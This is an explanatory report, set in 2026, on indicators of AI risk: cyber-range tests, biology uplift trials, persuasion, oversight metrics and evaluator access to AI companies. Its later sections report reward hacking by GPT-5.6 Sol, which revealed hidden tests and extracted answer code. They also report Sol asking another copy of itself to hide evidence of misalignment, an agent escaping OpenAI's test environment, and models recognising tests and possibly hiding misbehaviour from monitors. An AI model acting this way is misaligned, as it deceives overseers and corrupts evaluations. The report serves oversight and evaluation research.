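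AISI also estimates a time horizon for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, for the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether their results reflect a new, faster trend or a single jump.

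Leaving out any one model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the task set is now too easy to measure the best models, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits how much computation a model can use on each task to keep results comparable over the years, and this understates what recent models can do.

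OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability "Critical", the level above "High". In the model's system card, OpenAI applies the rating to "many well-protected systems", not all of them, and assumes that Astra has the right tools and access. The security company Irregular tested the model together with OpenAI, using challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

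Simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones in several ways. The Last Ones had no defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to intruders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and that the network had no cloud services or real users. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. The tests are therefore much better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of whether it could break in from outside undetected.

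The tests probably understate the danger in other ways. AISI did not let a person guide the models, and it thinks better software around them or a larger budget could improve the results. It called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Many real networks are also badly maintained. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, warns that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, though he doesn't think the result proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

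Criminals already use weaker tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. These attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited old weaknesses and gave attackers no new powers. In November an attack disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, though benefit and pension payments continued as normal. The prime minister said the attack appeared to involve AI.

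To cause mass harm, an attacker would have to disable something people cannot live without and keep it disabled. The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* lists airports, hospitals and power stations as the places at risk. Such an attack could kill people if a hospital lost its systems for days. But most ransomware gangs want money, and mass deaths would draw much more police attention. A hostile state at war, or an agent with no regard for the consequences, might not be so restrained.

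### Biological weapons

A contagious disease could do far more damage than most cyber attacks, because it spreads without further effort from the attacker. But there is much less evidence on whether AI helps people make one than on whether it helps them carry out cyber attacks.

The most direct test is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks chosen to resemble the steps of making a virus. A random half could use AI models, and the rest had ordinary internet access. The main outcome was completion of the core series of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the others managed.

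Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial was too small to detect a modest effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, which is wide given that only about one person in 15 succeeded without AI. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help.

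Models have improved a great deal since then, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with the models of 2026. Trials with novices also measure only part of the danger. A beginner may lack the practical skill to follow good advice that a trained biologist could carry out, though the biologist might need less of it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a clear wish to kill, yet its biological attacks in the 1990s failed. If a group like that mainly lacked expertise, a model that could diagnose its mistakes might make a large difference.

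Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could help more expert groups make new weapons that could be worse than anything in the past. Anthropic protects its strongest models as though they had reached CB-1. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

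This judgement is compatible with the trial's results because it concerns stronger models and more capable users. It is less certain than a measurement, since Anthropic cannot ethically test whether a group could build a weapon and has to infer the answer from safer tasks and expert opinion. The company has a commercial reason to conclude that its model is safe enough to sell, but it had no obvious one to admit that the model could help well-resourced attackers.

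For now, the other obstacles to a biological attack probably protect people more than any lack of ability in the models. An attacker also needs a model without safeguards, a laboratory and materials, and very few people who have all of these want to cause an epidemic. But a single successful attack might cause mass harm, whereas a hacker would probably have to attack many organisations to do comparable damage.

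### Persuasion

AI could also cause harm by persuading people, for instance by changing the result of an election or talking an employee into breaking security rules. The June 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was much better than professional canvassers at raising donations and more persuasive than champion debaters. This makes it hard to argue that human skill sets a low limit on how persuasive AI can be in conversation.

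Persuading one person in a conversation is still far from gaining political power. People in an experiment have agreed to take part, but voters can close the chat window. Suppose an AI campaign gets one voter in ten to have a conversation, and 3% of those voters switch from one candidate to the other. That is 0.3% of all voters, which changes the margin between the candidates by 0.6 percentage points. This could decide a close election, but most elections are not so close. The effect might also fade before polling day, and the other side could run a similar campaign.

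A company that controls a widely used assistant would find it much easier to reach voters, because people already talk to the assistant every day. It could also influence them gradually, without an obvious campaign. This is one form of the central control that worries LeCun.

Persuading a few well-placed people, such as an engineer with the right password, may be a more direct route to mass harm than persuading 100,000 voters. However, asking an engineer to risk her job is very different from asking a stranger for a donation, and the engineer may have colleagues who would notice. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are a reason to test this kind of persuasion, but they do not show that it would work.

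### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

In cybersecurity, defenders can use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do, just as they already use fuzzers. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, describes how AI could strengthen systems, help investigate threats and automate responses to attacks. Developers can also give defenders a head start by letting them use a model before others can. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

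The head start may be short. Epoch AI mentions that sceptics considered GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. When a rival's model has similar abilities, one company's restrictions protect people only if the rival is also careful about who can use its model.

Low costs help attackers more than defenders, because an attacker can ignore failed attempts while every organisation has to find and fix its own weaknesses. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, down from $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts. Even if only one attempt in 100 succeeded against a real network, about 60 organisations would suffer a break-in. This estimate leaves out the cost of first getting into each network, and real defences might lower the success rate much further.

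A software maker can fix a flaw for all its users with a single update, but only if they install it. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, and to take systems offline if nobody can maintain them. A hospital may be unable to do either without cancelling treatment. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, complains that Britain has spent decades doing "tech on the cheap". In an earlier assessment, the NCSC predicted a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and many that do not. A well-funded software company could easily become safer over the next two years while a local council becomes less safe.

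AI may also change which kinds of attack are worthwhile. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if attackers and defenders can find software flaws equally well, the advantage shifts to areas where people still add something. These include attacking physical equipment and recruiting insiders, whom better software would do little to stop.

In biology, defenders are at a greater disadvantage because they cannot immunise a population overnight. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and that was exceptionally fast. AI could shorten the design stage, but trials and manufacturing would still take time. Checking orders for synthetic DNA and watching for unusual outbreaks could therefore be more useful than a better way to design vaccines after an attack.

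### How long defenders have to prepare

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its developer cannot then withdraw it or monitor how people use it, and a user with some technical skill can usually remove its safeguards. Once an open-weight model is as capable as a dangerous closed model, restricting access to the closed model does little to prevent harm. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up.

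Epoch AI puts the lag at about four months for general capability. AISI's estimates for hacking depend on the test, according to The Decoder. They are about four months for short, self-contained tasks and about seven months for cyber ranges, although AISI considers the second figure weaker because it comes from fewer tests. In 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. Counting from Astra's release on 3 September 2026 gives these dates:

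| Estimate | Lag | When open models would match Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | About 4 months | Early January 2027 |
| AISI, self-contained cyber tasks | About 4 months | Early January 2027 |
| AISI, cyber ranges | About 7 months | Early April 2027 |
| AISI, cyber tests in 2025 | 6 to 10 months | March to July 2027 |

Haigh similarly expects open models to reach Astra's level of hacking ability during 2027. These dates assume that open models' lag behind the leading models stays the same. AISI compared models up to February 2026 and warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The wait would be much shorter if someone stole Astra itself, which is partly why OpenAI encrypts the stored copies of the model.

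A short lag also means open models are never far behind in ability. If the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the best model can, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% as long.

In four months, a competent company can install updates and remove unnecessary connections to the internet, but that is too little time to replace an old hospital system. Even the Covid-19 vaccine programme took much longer. Defenders can get more time by testing a new model before the public has access to it, but this helps only if they use the time to make fixes.

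### Evidence that the danger is near or remote

Results on harder versions of the existing tests could change these judgements a great deal.

| Field | Danger would look nearer if | Danger would look more remote if |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Models got into a hardened network from outside while a security team was fighting back | They kept failing against such a team, even with large budgets and human help |
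| Biology | People with some training succeeded much more often with a current model | A large trial found little benefit for either novices or trained people |
| Persuasion | AI changed votes, or got staff to break security rules | Its effects faded within weeks, or cancelled out when both sides used it |

AISI plans to run a new version of Zero Energy from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. That should help show whether breaking into the network is still a serious obstacle. The most useful addition would be a security team that responds to the attack, because the lack of one is the main reason to doubt that the current results apply to well-defended organisations.

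A new biology trial would need about 640 people, four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited for the first, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from the 6.6% success rate. Researchers could use fewer if they chose a task that more people complete or recruited participants with some training. Trained participants would also be more like the groups that worry Anthropic most.

Researchers can test more cheaply whether dangerous hacking ability is spreading by running each new open-weight model on Zero Energy. If one solves it by the spring of 2027, anyone who can afford the computing power will have a tool that AISI did not expect to exist in 2026. If none does by the end of that year, defenders will have had at least a year longer than the four-month estimate implies.

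## Which indicators to track and how to read them

A leading indicator changes before the event people want to predict, and a lagging indicator changes only afterwards. The same indicator can lag one event and lead another. The July attack on Hugging Face was a lagging indicator that agents could get out of OpenAI's test environment. It was also a leading indicator of something worse, if Christiano is right about where such behaviour leads.

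| Question | What the indicator measures | Who has the data | Leads or lags | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast is capability rising? | Length of task that agents complete 80% of the time | Outside evaluators | Leads the automation of jobs | Ability at work that a computer cannot score |
| | Judgement, such as choosing what to research | Outside evaluators, for a few tasks | Leads the automation of research | Whether those few tasks represent the whole job |
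| | Firms' use of AI | Statistical agencies | Lags | Danger that begins inside an AI company |
| Is AI speeding up its own development? | Success on a developer's real research tasks | Developers | Leads full automation | Whether staff now hand over harder tasks |
| | Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Developers | Lags | How much of the gain AI caused |
| Do systems stay within their instructions? | Unauthorised actions per hour of agent work | Developers | Leads severe incidents | Misbehaviour that nobody detected |
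| | Faults in AI's work that get past human review | Developers | Lags | Faults that nobody has found yet |
| Could they cause mass harm? | Success against defended test networks | Government testers | Leads | Whether anyone will attempt a real attack |
| | Benefit of AI to people doing biology tasks | Research groups | Leads, but trials are slow | What a well-funded group of experts could do |

Success on real research tasks is probably the most useful of these indicators, because Christiano's feedback loop depends on that work. It can also differ greatly from benchmark results. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success at OpenAI on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and at Google on tasks that take about nine minutes. Capability scores would imply time horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, who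 may need up to ten times as long as specialists.

METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people get the same improvement for the same money. AI is better value than people only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, which could spend up to $10,000 per run, had horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, but the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The measure usefully prices both labour and computing power in dollars, but METR has tried it on only one contest, and stronger models have come out since.

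### CSET's ladder of research tasks

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) lists indicators from a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. The participants, who included officials, academics and staff of frontier AI companies, wanted to measure AI systems' broad abilities, their performance on AI research tasks, and changes inside AI companies.

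The research tasks range from engineering at the lowest level, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to setting a research strategy at the highest. AI cannot fully automate research until it can do the highest-level work, and there may be little data on that work until shortly before full automation. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI progresses through the lower-level tasks, but they knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy. The November tests by Kinniment and colleagues, in which models had to design evaluations, are an early attempt to fill that gap.

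Changes inside companies reflect real work but usually appear later. A company that laid off junior engineers while hiring research scientists might expect AI to replace the engineers soon. But if automation came quickly, AI could sideline researchers before hiring patterns changed.

The workshop report marks three indicators as both feasible to collect and especially valuable: the length of tasks AI can do, the pace of research progress, and the impressions of AI researchers. METR's original tasks for measuring task length have since become too easy for the best models. As for researchers' impressions, METR considers informal staff estimates very weak evidence.

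Better data may not end the argument, because each side can explain away results it did not expect. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a lack of general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software that they thought someone would soon fix. Forecasters could reduce this problem by writing down in advance which results would change their minds.

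### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, ask whether people can keep control of research that AI increasingly does. They define an oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Oversight means understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing code. AI could shrink the gap between the oversight research needs and the oversight it gets, either by making fewer mistakes than people or by freeing researchers to check more of its work. It could widen the gap by producing more work, in a form that people find harder to understand. Researchers might also spend the time they save on building the next model instead of on oversight.

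Suppose 200 of the changes that AI makes to a company's software each week need careful review, and staff review 150 of them, leaving a gap of 50. A year later, 600 changes need review and staff review 300. Staff are reviewing twice as many changes, but the gap has grown sixfold, to 300. No company could calculate the gap this precisely, because people disagree about how much review is necessary. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on how the need for oversight changes, rather than on its absolute level.

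This table lists the 14 proposed metrics. The first eight mainly concern how much research AI does or could do, the next four how much oversight it needs, and the last two how well oversight works.

| Metric | What it could reveal | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Tests are tidier than research |
| AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result | The answer depends on how skilled the people are |
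| Computing power needed for a fixed score | How fast methods are improving | The best achievable score may not rise |
| Staff reports on AI use and productivity | Where AI helps most | People misjudge their own gains |
| Researchers' use of time | A shift from doing research to directing AI | Software cannot record thinking away from the screen |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether fewer people can do the research | Companies may keep hiring until AI needs no help |
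| Division of computing power | Growing use of AI agents inside the company | Customer demand also changes the division |
| Computing's share of research spending | Machines replacing labour | A larger training run has the same effect |
| Tests for misalignment | How likely models are to misbehave | Models may recognise the test |
| AI's part in major decisions | How much damage a mistake could do | Staff may play down AI's role |
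| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Misbehaviour in real work | Successful concealment lowers the count |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How much freedom the company gives AI | Human approval may be a formality elsewhere |
| Drills in which a model tries to sabotage research | How often oversight catches it | A drill does not show whether models would try unprompted |
| Faults in AI's work, by level of review | How much gets past reviewers | Reviewers may miss faults typical of AI |

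The metrics are most useful together. If AI takes part in more major decisions while faults in its work become more common, the oversight gap is probably growing. A company could also compare its safety and capability teams to see whether AI speeds up capability work more than safety work.

Most of these metrics lag, so by the time they look alarming there may be little time left to respond. They could also miss the most important change. If AI did 95% of research tasks but people still had to set the direction, progress might remain fairly slow. Automating the last 5% could speed up progress dramatically, but the share of automated tasks would rise by only five percentage points.

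### How an earlier list has fared

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from early 2025, lists signs that would distinguish a fast path to AGI from a slow one. Its author expected a fast path to bring major progress on many of them in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

| Sign of a fast path | Has it appeared? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman scores in mathematics and coding | Largely | 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026 |
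| Similar gains on tasks without clear answers | Not yet | METR's researchers found no AI-designed evaluation useful |
| Long tasks in real workplaces | Partly | OpenAI's agents complete about 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks |
| Resistance to tricks and silly mistakes | Unclear | Good results in narrow tests, but no broad measure |
| Widespread use of agents | Partly | 40% of the largest firms in McKinsey's survey are scaling them up |
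| Use beyond early adopters | Not yet | 22% of US firms use AI at all |
| A larger model with gains on many fronts | Yes, but late | Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, not by the end of 2025 |
| Rapid growth in spending on computing power | Yes | Spending on training has grown about 2.5-fold a year |
| One breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models | Unclear | No obvious successor in public |

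By the list's standard, this falls well short of a fast path, since two signs have not appeared and several others have only partly appeared. However, the list's author acknowledged that slow adoption might reflect inertia or regulation. That would not count against early AGI unless it also held back AI development.

High mathematics scores do little to distinguish the two scenarios, because they fit both. In the same essay's slow scenario, FrontierMath results also become ever more impressive, but the gains stay within neat problems with definite answers. Progress on tasks without clear answers distinguishes the scenarios much better, and there the evidence still favours the slow one.

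Waiting for breakthroughs did not help much either. One commenter on the essay objected that companies might greatly speed up their research just by scaling existing methods. Progress at Anthropic has since doubled without an obvious breakthrough, although a company could keep a new technique secret.

The author thought the most important question was how much AI was accelerating AI research, but doubted that outsiders would see it. The slow scenario allowed for AI making researchers about twice as productive. By Cotra's estimate, the doubling at Anthropic requires a much larger productivity gain, which favours the fast scenario on this question.

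### How measures fail

A test can measure a model's limit only if the model fails some of it. METR had too few hard tasks to measure the limit of Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. If time horizons double every four months, the confidence interval for that model spans more than a year of progress. The model's central estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but as Lee explains, nobody could tell whether progress had sped up.

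Cheating can distort a result even more. METR (2026) detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task the model used its trial submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the answer. Its 50% time horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts:

- 11.3 hours if they count as failures (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours)
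- 71 hours if METR discards them (13 to 11,400 hours)
- over 270 hours if they count as successes

The gap between 11 and 270 hours amounts to about 18 months of progress at the four-month rate. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so that choice is not neutral. METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models, which is reasonable, but it means the judgement can't also serve as new evidence for the trend.

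Some tests contain mistakes. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a model that solved all 500 correctly might score only 84%. Higher scores may partly reflect memory, since OpenAI found that models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A trend that combines scores from before and after such a revision reflects changes in the test as well as in the models.

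The harness can matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. Researchers should keep the harness the same when they measure a trend, but use the best one a capable attacker could build when they judge how dangerous a model is.

Models that recognise when they are being tested may behave better in tests than in real use. Chan and colleagues write that frontier models increasingly recognise tests, so test results could understate misalignment. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about its test environment, and OpenAI reported that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

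METR nevertheless found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught it and would probably catch something worse. METR said it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A fall in incidents could therefore mean that models are behaving better or that they are hiding misbehaviour better. Sabotage drills could help distinguish the two. If monitors catch deliberate sabotage as often as before while incidents in ordinary work fall, the improvement is more likely to be real.

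Public scores also leave out models that companies have not released, and counting those models raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells. A growing gap would be a warning and would also make public benchmarks less useful.

Self-reports can be inflated, as when the programmers in METR's 2025 experiment wrongly thought AI had sped them up. Counts of output can be inflated too. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer code. Some of his colleagues disagree with him.

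Competition probably makes several of these problems worse. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time horizons. This gives them a reason to train models on tasks like METR's, which could raise scores faster than ability at other work.

Even a test without these faults may not show *how much* better one model is than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the degree Celsius, a unit that always represents the same difference. An extra point on an index might be a small gain at one level and a large one at another. Benchmarks are therefore better at ranking models than at showing whether progress has doubled, which is a good reason to combine them with measures in natural units, such as dollars or faults per thousand changes.

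### How far one result should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress is fast enough to bring AGI by 2030. She then sees a result that is four times as likely if progress is fast as if it is slow. Her odds start at 30 to 70, and the result multiplies the first number by four:

30 × 4 : 70 = 120 : 70

Her new probability is 120 / 190, or 63%. If she mistakenly counts the same result again, the odds become 480 to 70 and her probability rises to 87%, even though she has learned nothing new.

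This mistake is easy to make because one finding can reach people by several routes. Three articles about METR's work at Anthropic may all describe one investigation. Different measurements can also overlap. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics, but all three track many of the same models. Naam also shows Benjamin Todd's estimate that the best models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's capability index, so it adds little to the evidence from the index.

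A result that overlaps with an earlier one can still provide some evidence. If a forecaster puts the probability of fast progress at 63% after the first measurement, and the second result is then only 1.2 times as likely under fast progress as without it, her probability should rise to 67%.

The calculation also shows why CSET's two camps can disagree about the same data. Someone who thinks that better coding leads to better research might consider a coding result four times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress. Someone who expects coding to improve in either case would consider it equally likely under both. If both start with a 30% probability of fast progress, the first ends at 63% and the second stays at 30%. To settle the disagreement, they would need a result on which their predictions differ, such as whether experts accept research that agents did alone.

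### How often an alarm is right

A monitor could combine several indicators into an alarm for a particular event, such as a company's AI starting to do research without human help. Suppose the event has a 5% chance of happening in any quarter. The alarm goes off in 90% of the quarters in which it happens and in 10% of those in which it does not. In 1,000 quarters, the results would on average be:

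| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Event does not happen | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about one in three, are correct, even though the alarm catches nine events out of ten. False alarms outnumber real ones because far more quarters pass without an event than with one. A year without the event has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

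An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. It raises the estimated probability of the event from 5% to 32%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.6%. If the event could be catastrophic, 32% is high enough to justify an urgent investigation.

Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the few events still missed. With a false-alarm rate of 2% instead of 10%, about 70% of alarms would be correct. Catching every event while keeping the 10% rate would raise the figure only from 32% to 34%. A second alarm with the same accuracy could also help. When both went off, the event would be real 81% of the time, provided their errors were independent. If both relied on the same company's benchmark scores, the second might add almost no information.

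## Who can see inside AI companies, and with what powers

Many of the best indicators exist only in AI companies' own records. Outsiders can't count how often OpenAI's agents break their instructions per hour of work, or plot the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, unless the company publishes the data, lets an evaluator see it, or has to report it by law. They can also monitor companies indirectly by tracking chips and electricity.

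| Arrangement | What it covers | How often | Who controls publication | What happens if a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own risk reports | Whatever the company selects | Every few months | The company | Nothing, unless a law requires the report |
| Outside review of those reports | The report and any private evidence the company shares | After the report | The reviewer, subject to redactions | The reviewer can say so in public |
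| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems and staff | Continuously | At the highest level of access, the evaluator, subject to redactions | The evaluator can say so in public |
| EU AI Act | Documents and, if necessary, the model itself | When the European Commission asks | Mainly the Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, summaries of risk assessments, serious incidents | Every three months, and after incidents | The company for its plans, the state for the rest | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
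| Monitoring from outside | Chips, buildings and power use | Continuously, in principle | Whoever does the monitoring | The company has little to refuse |

### Company reports and their reviewers

A reader can learn little from a company's conclusion alone. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the report. Other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. A reader without METR's knowledge could not have known that Anthropic's conclusion was right but inadequately supported.

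Some of that other evidence will be harder to get for newer models. Opus 4.6 was already on sale, so if it had automated a whole field, somebody outside Anthropic would probably have noticed. Outsiders don't have that chance with a model that only Anthropic's staff can use.

The August report had a different problem because it had a public and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their statements about AI's effect on the company's research. The public version said that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was compatible with the private estimate but left out most of the uncertainty about whether the speedup had already reached two.

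Outside review also takes time. The August report assessed the risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July. On 5 November, 113 days after the assessment date, METR published its view that those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models. If time horizons double every four months, they nearly doubled in those 113 days.

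thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review but had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed part of the report anyway.

### What METR could publish

METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic involved much more than reviewing a report. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, according to Brinsa, so it could analyse Anthropic's benchmark scores but not rerun the tests.

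Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table listing important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

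Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. They have to trust its reasoning as well as its honesty, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and METR's own staff disagreed about how to combine it. Without seeing that evidence, readers cannot tell whether a different team would have reached a different answer.

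Sam McCandlish of Anthropic explained the redactions in a statement that Chan and Huamani reproduce. He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The second reason is serious. If a rival could copy the methods that doubled Anthropic's pace, a report meant to warn about acceleration would cause more of it. But both reasons justify removing the same material, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic hid for safety and how much to protect its business. For example, Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes. Competitors would like to know what limits Anthropic's progress, but so would governments trying to judge whether that progress will keep accelerating.

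Other questions require much less secrecy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Rivals gain less commercial advantage from learning how agents misbehave than from learning how to train them faster. Public evidence on whether systems stay within their instructions may therefore improve quickly while evidence on research automation remains thin.

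*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. AI companies rarely share details with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mostly from public documents, which are usually too vague for them to copy the work. Scientists outside the industry could also help set standards if they knew what companies were doing. Publishing the evaluator's method also lets others judge the evaluator, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

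Her argument is most convincing for safety methods, which everyone benefits from sharing. For training methods, a second evaluator could examine the same redacted evidence without seeing METR's conclusion first. If the two evaluators agreed, the public would have better grounds for trusting the result, and no rival would learn anything from it. This would take another half-year of skilled work and add another group of people who might leak. METR (2026) manages the risk of leaks by sorting information into six confidentiality levels, from public to material that only a few of its own staff may see.

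### Embedded evaluators

In October Anthropic began giving METR more lasting access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can challenge these in public without revealing the redacted material.

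Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. Few outsiders have that kind of access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

1. Evaluators at the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report on these terms.
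2. Those at the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly.
3. Those at the highest tier have access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as the middle tier. METR was the only evaluator there in October.

Readers of an "independent evaluation" need to know which tier it came from. If SecureBio published nothing, outsiders could not tell whether it had found nothing important or had failed to get permission to publish.

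OpenAI promised something similar, but researchers consider the access it has granted much narrower. Before Anthropic's announcement, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to Reuters. METR responded by proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about limits on access. Anthropic's terms meet some of these demands, but the company wrote the terms itself and could presumably change them.

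Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison overstates the evaluators' authority, because bank inspectors work for the government and a bank cannot refuse to show them its loans.

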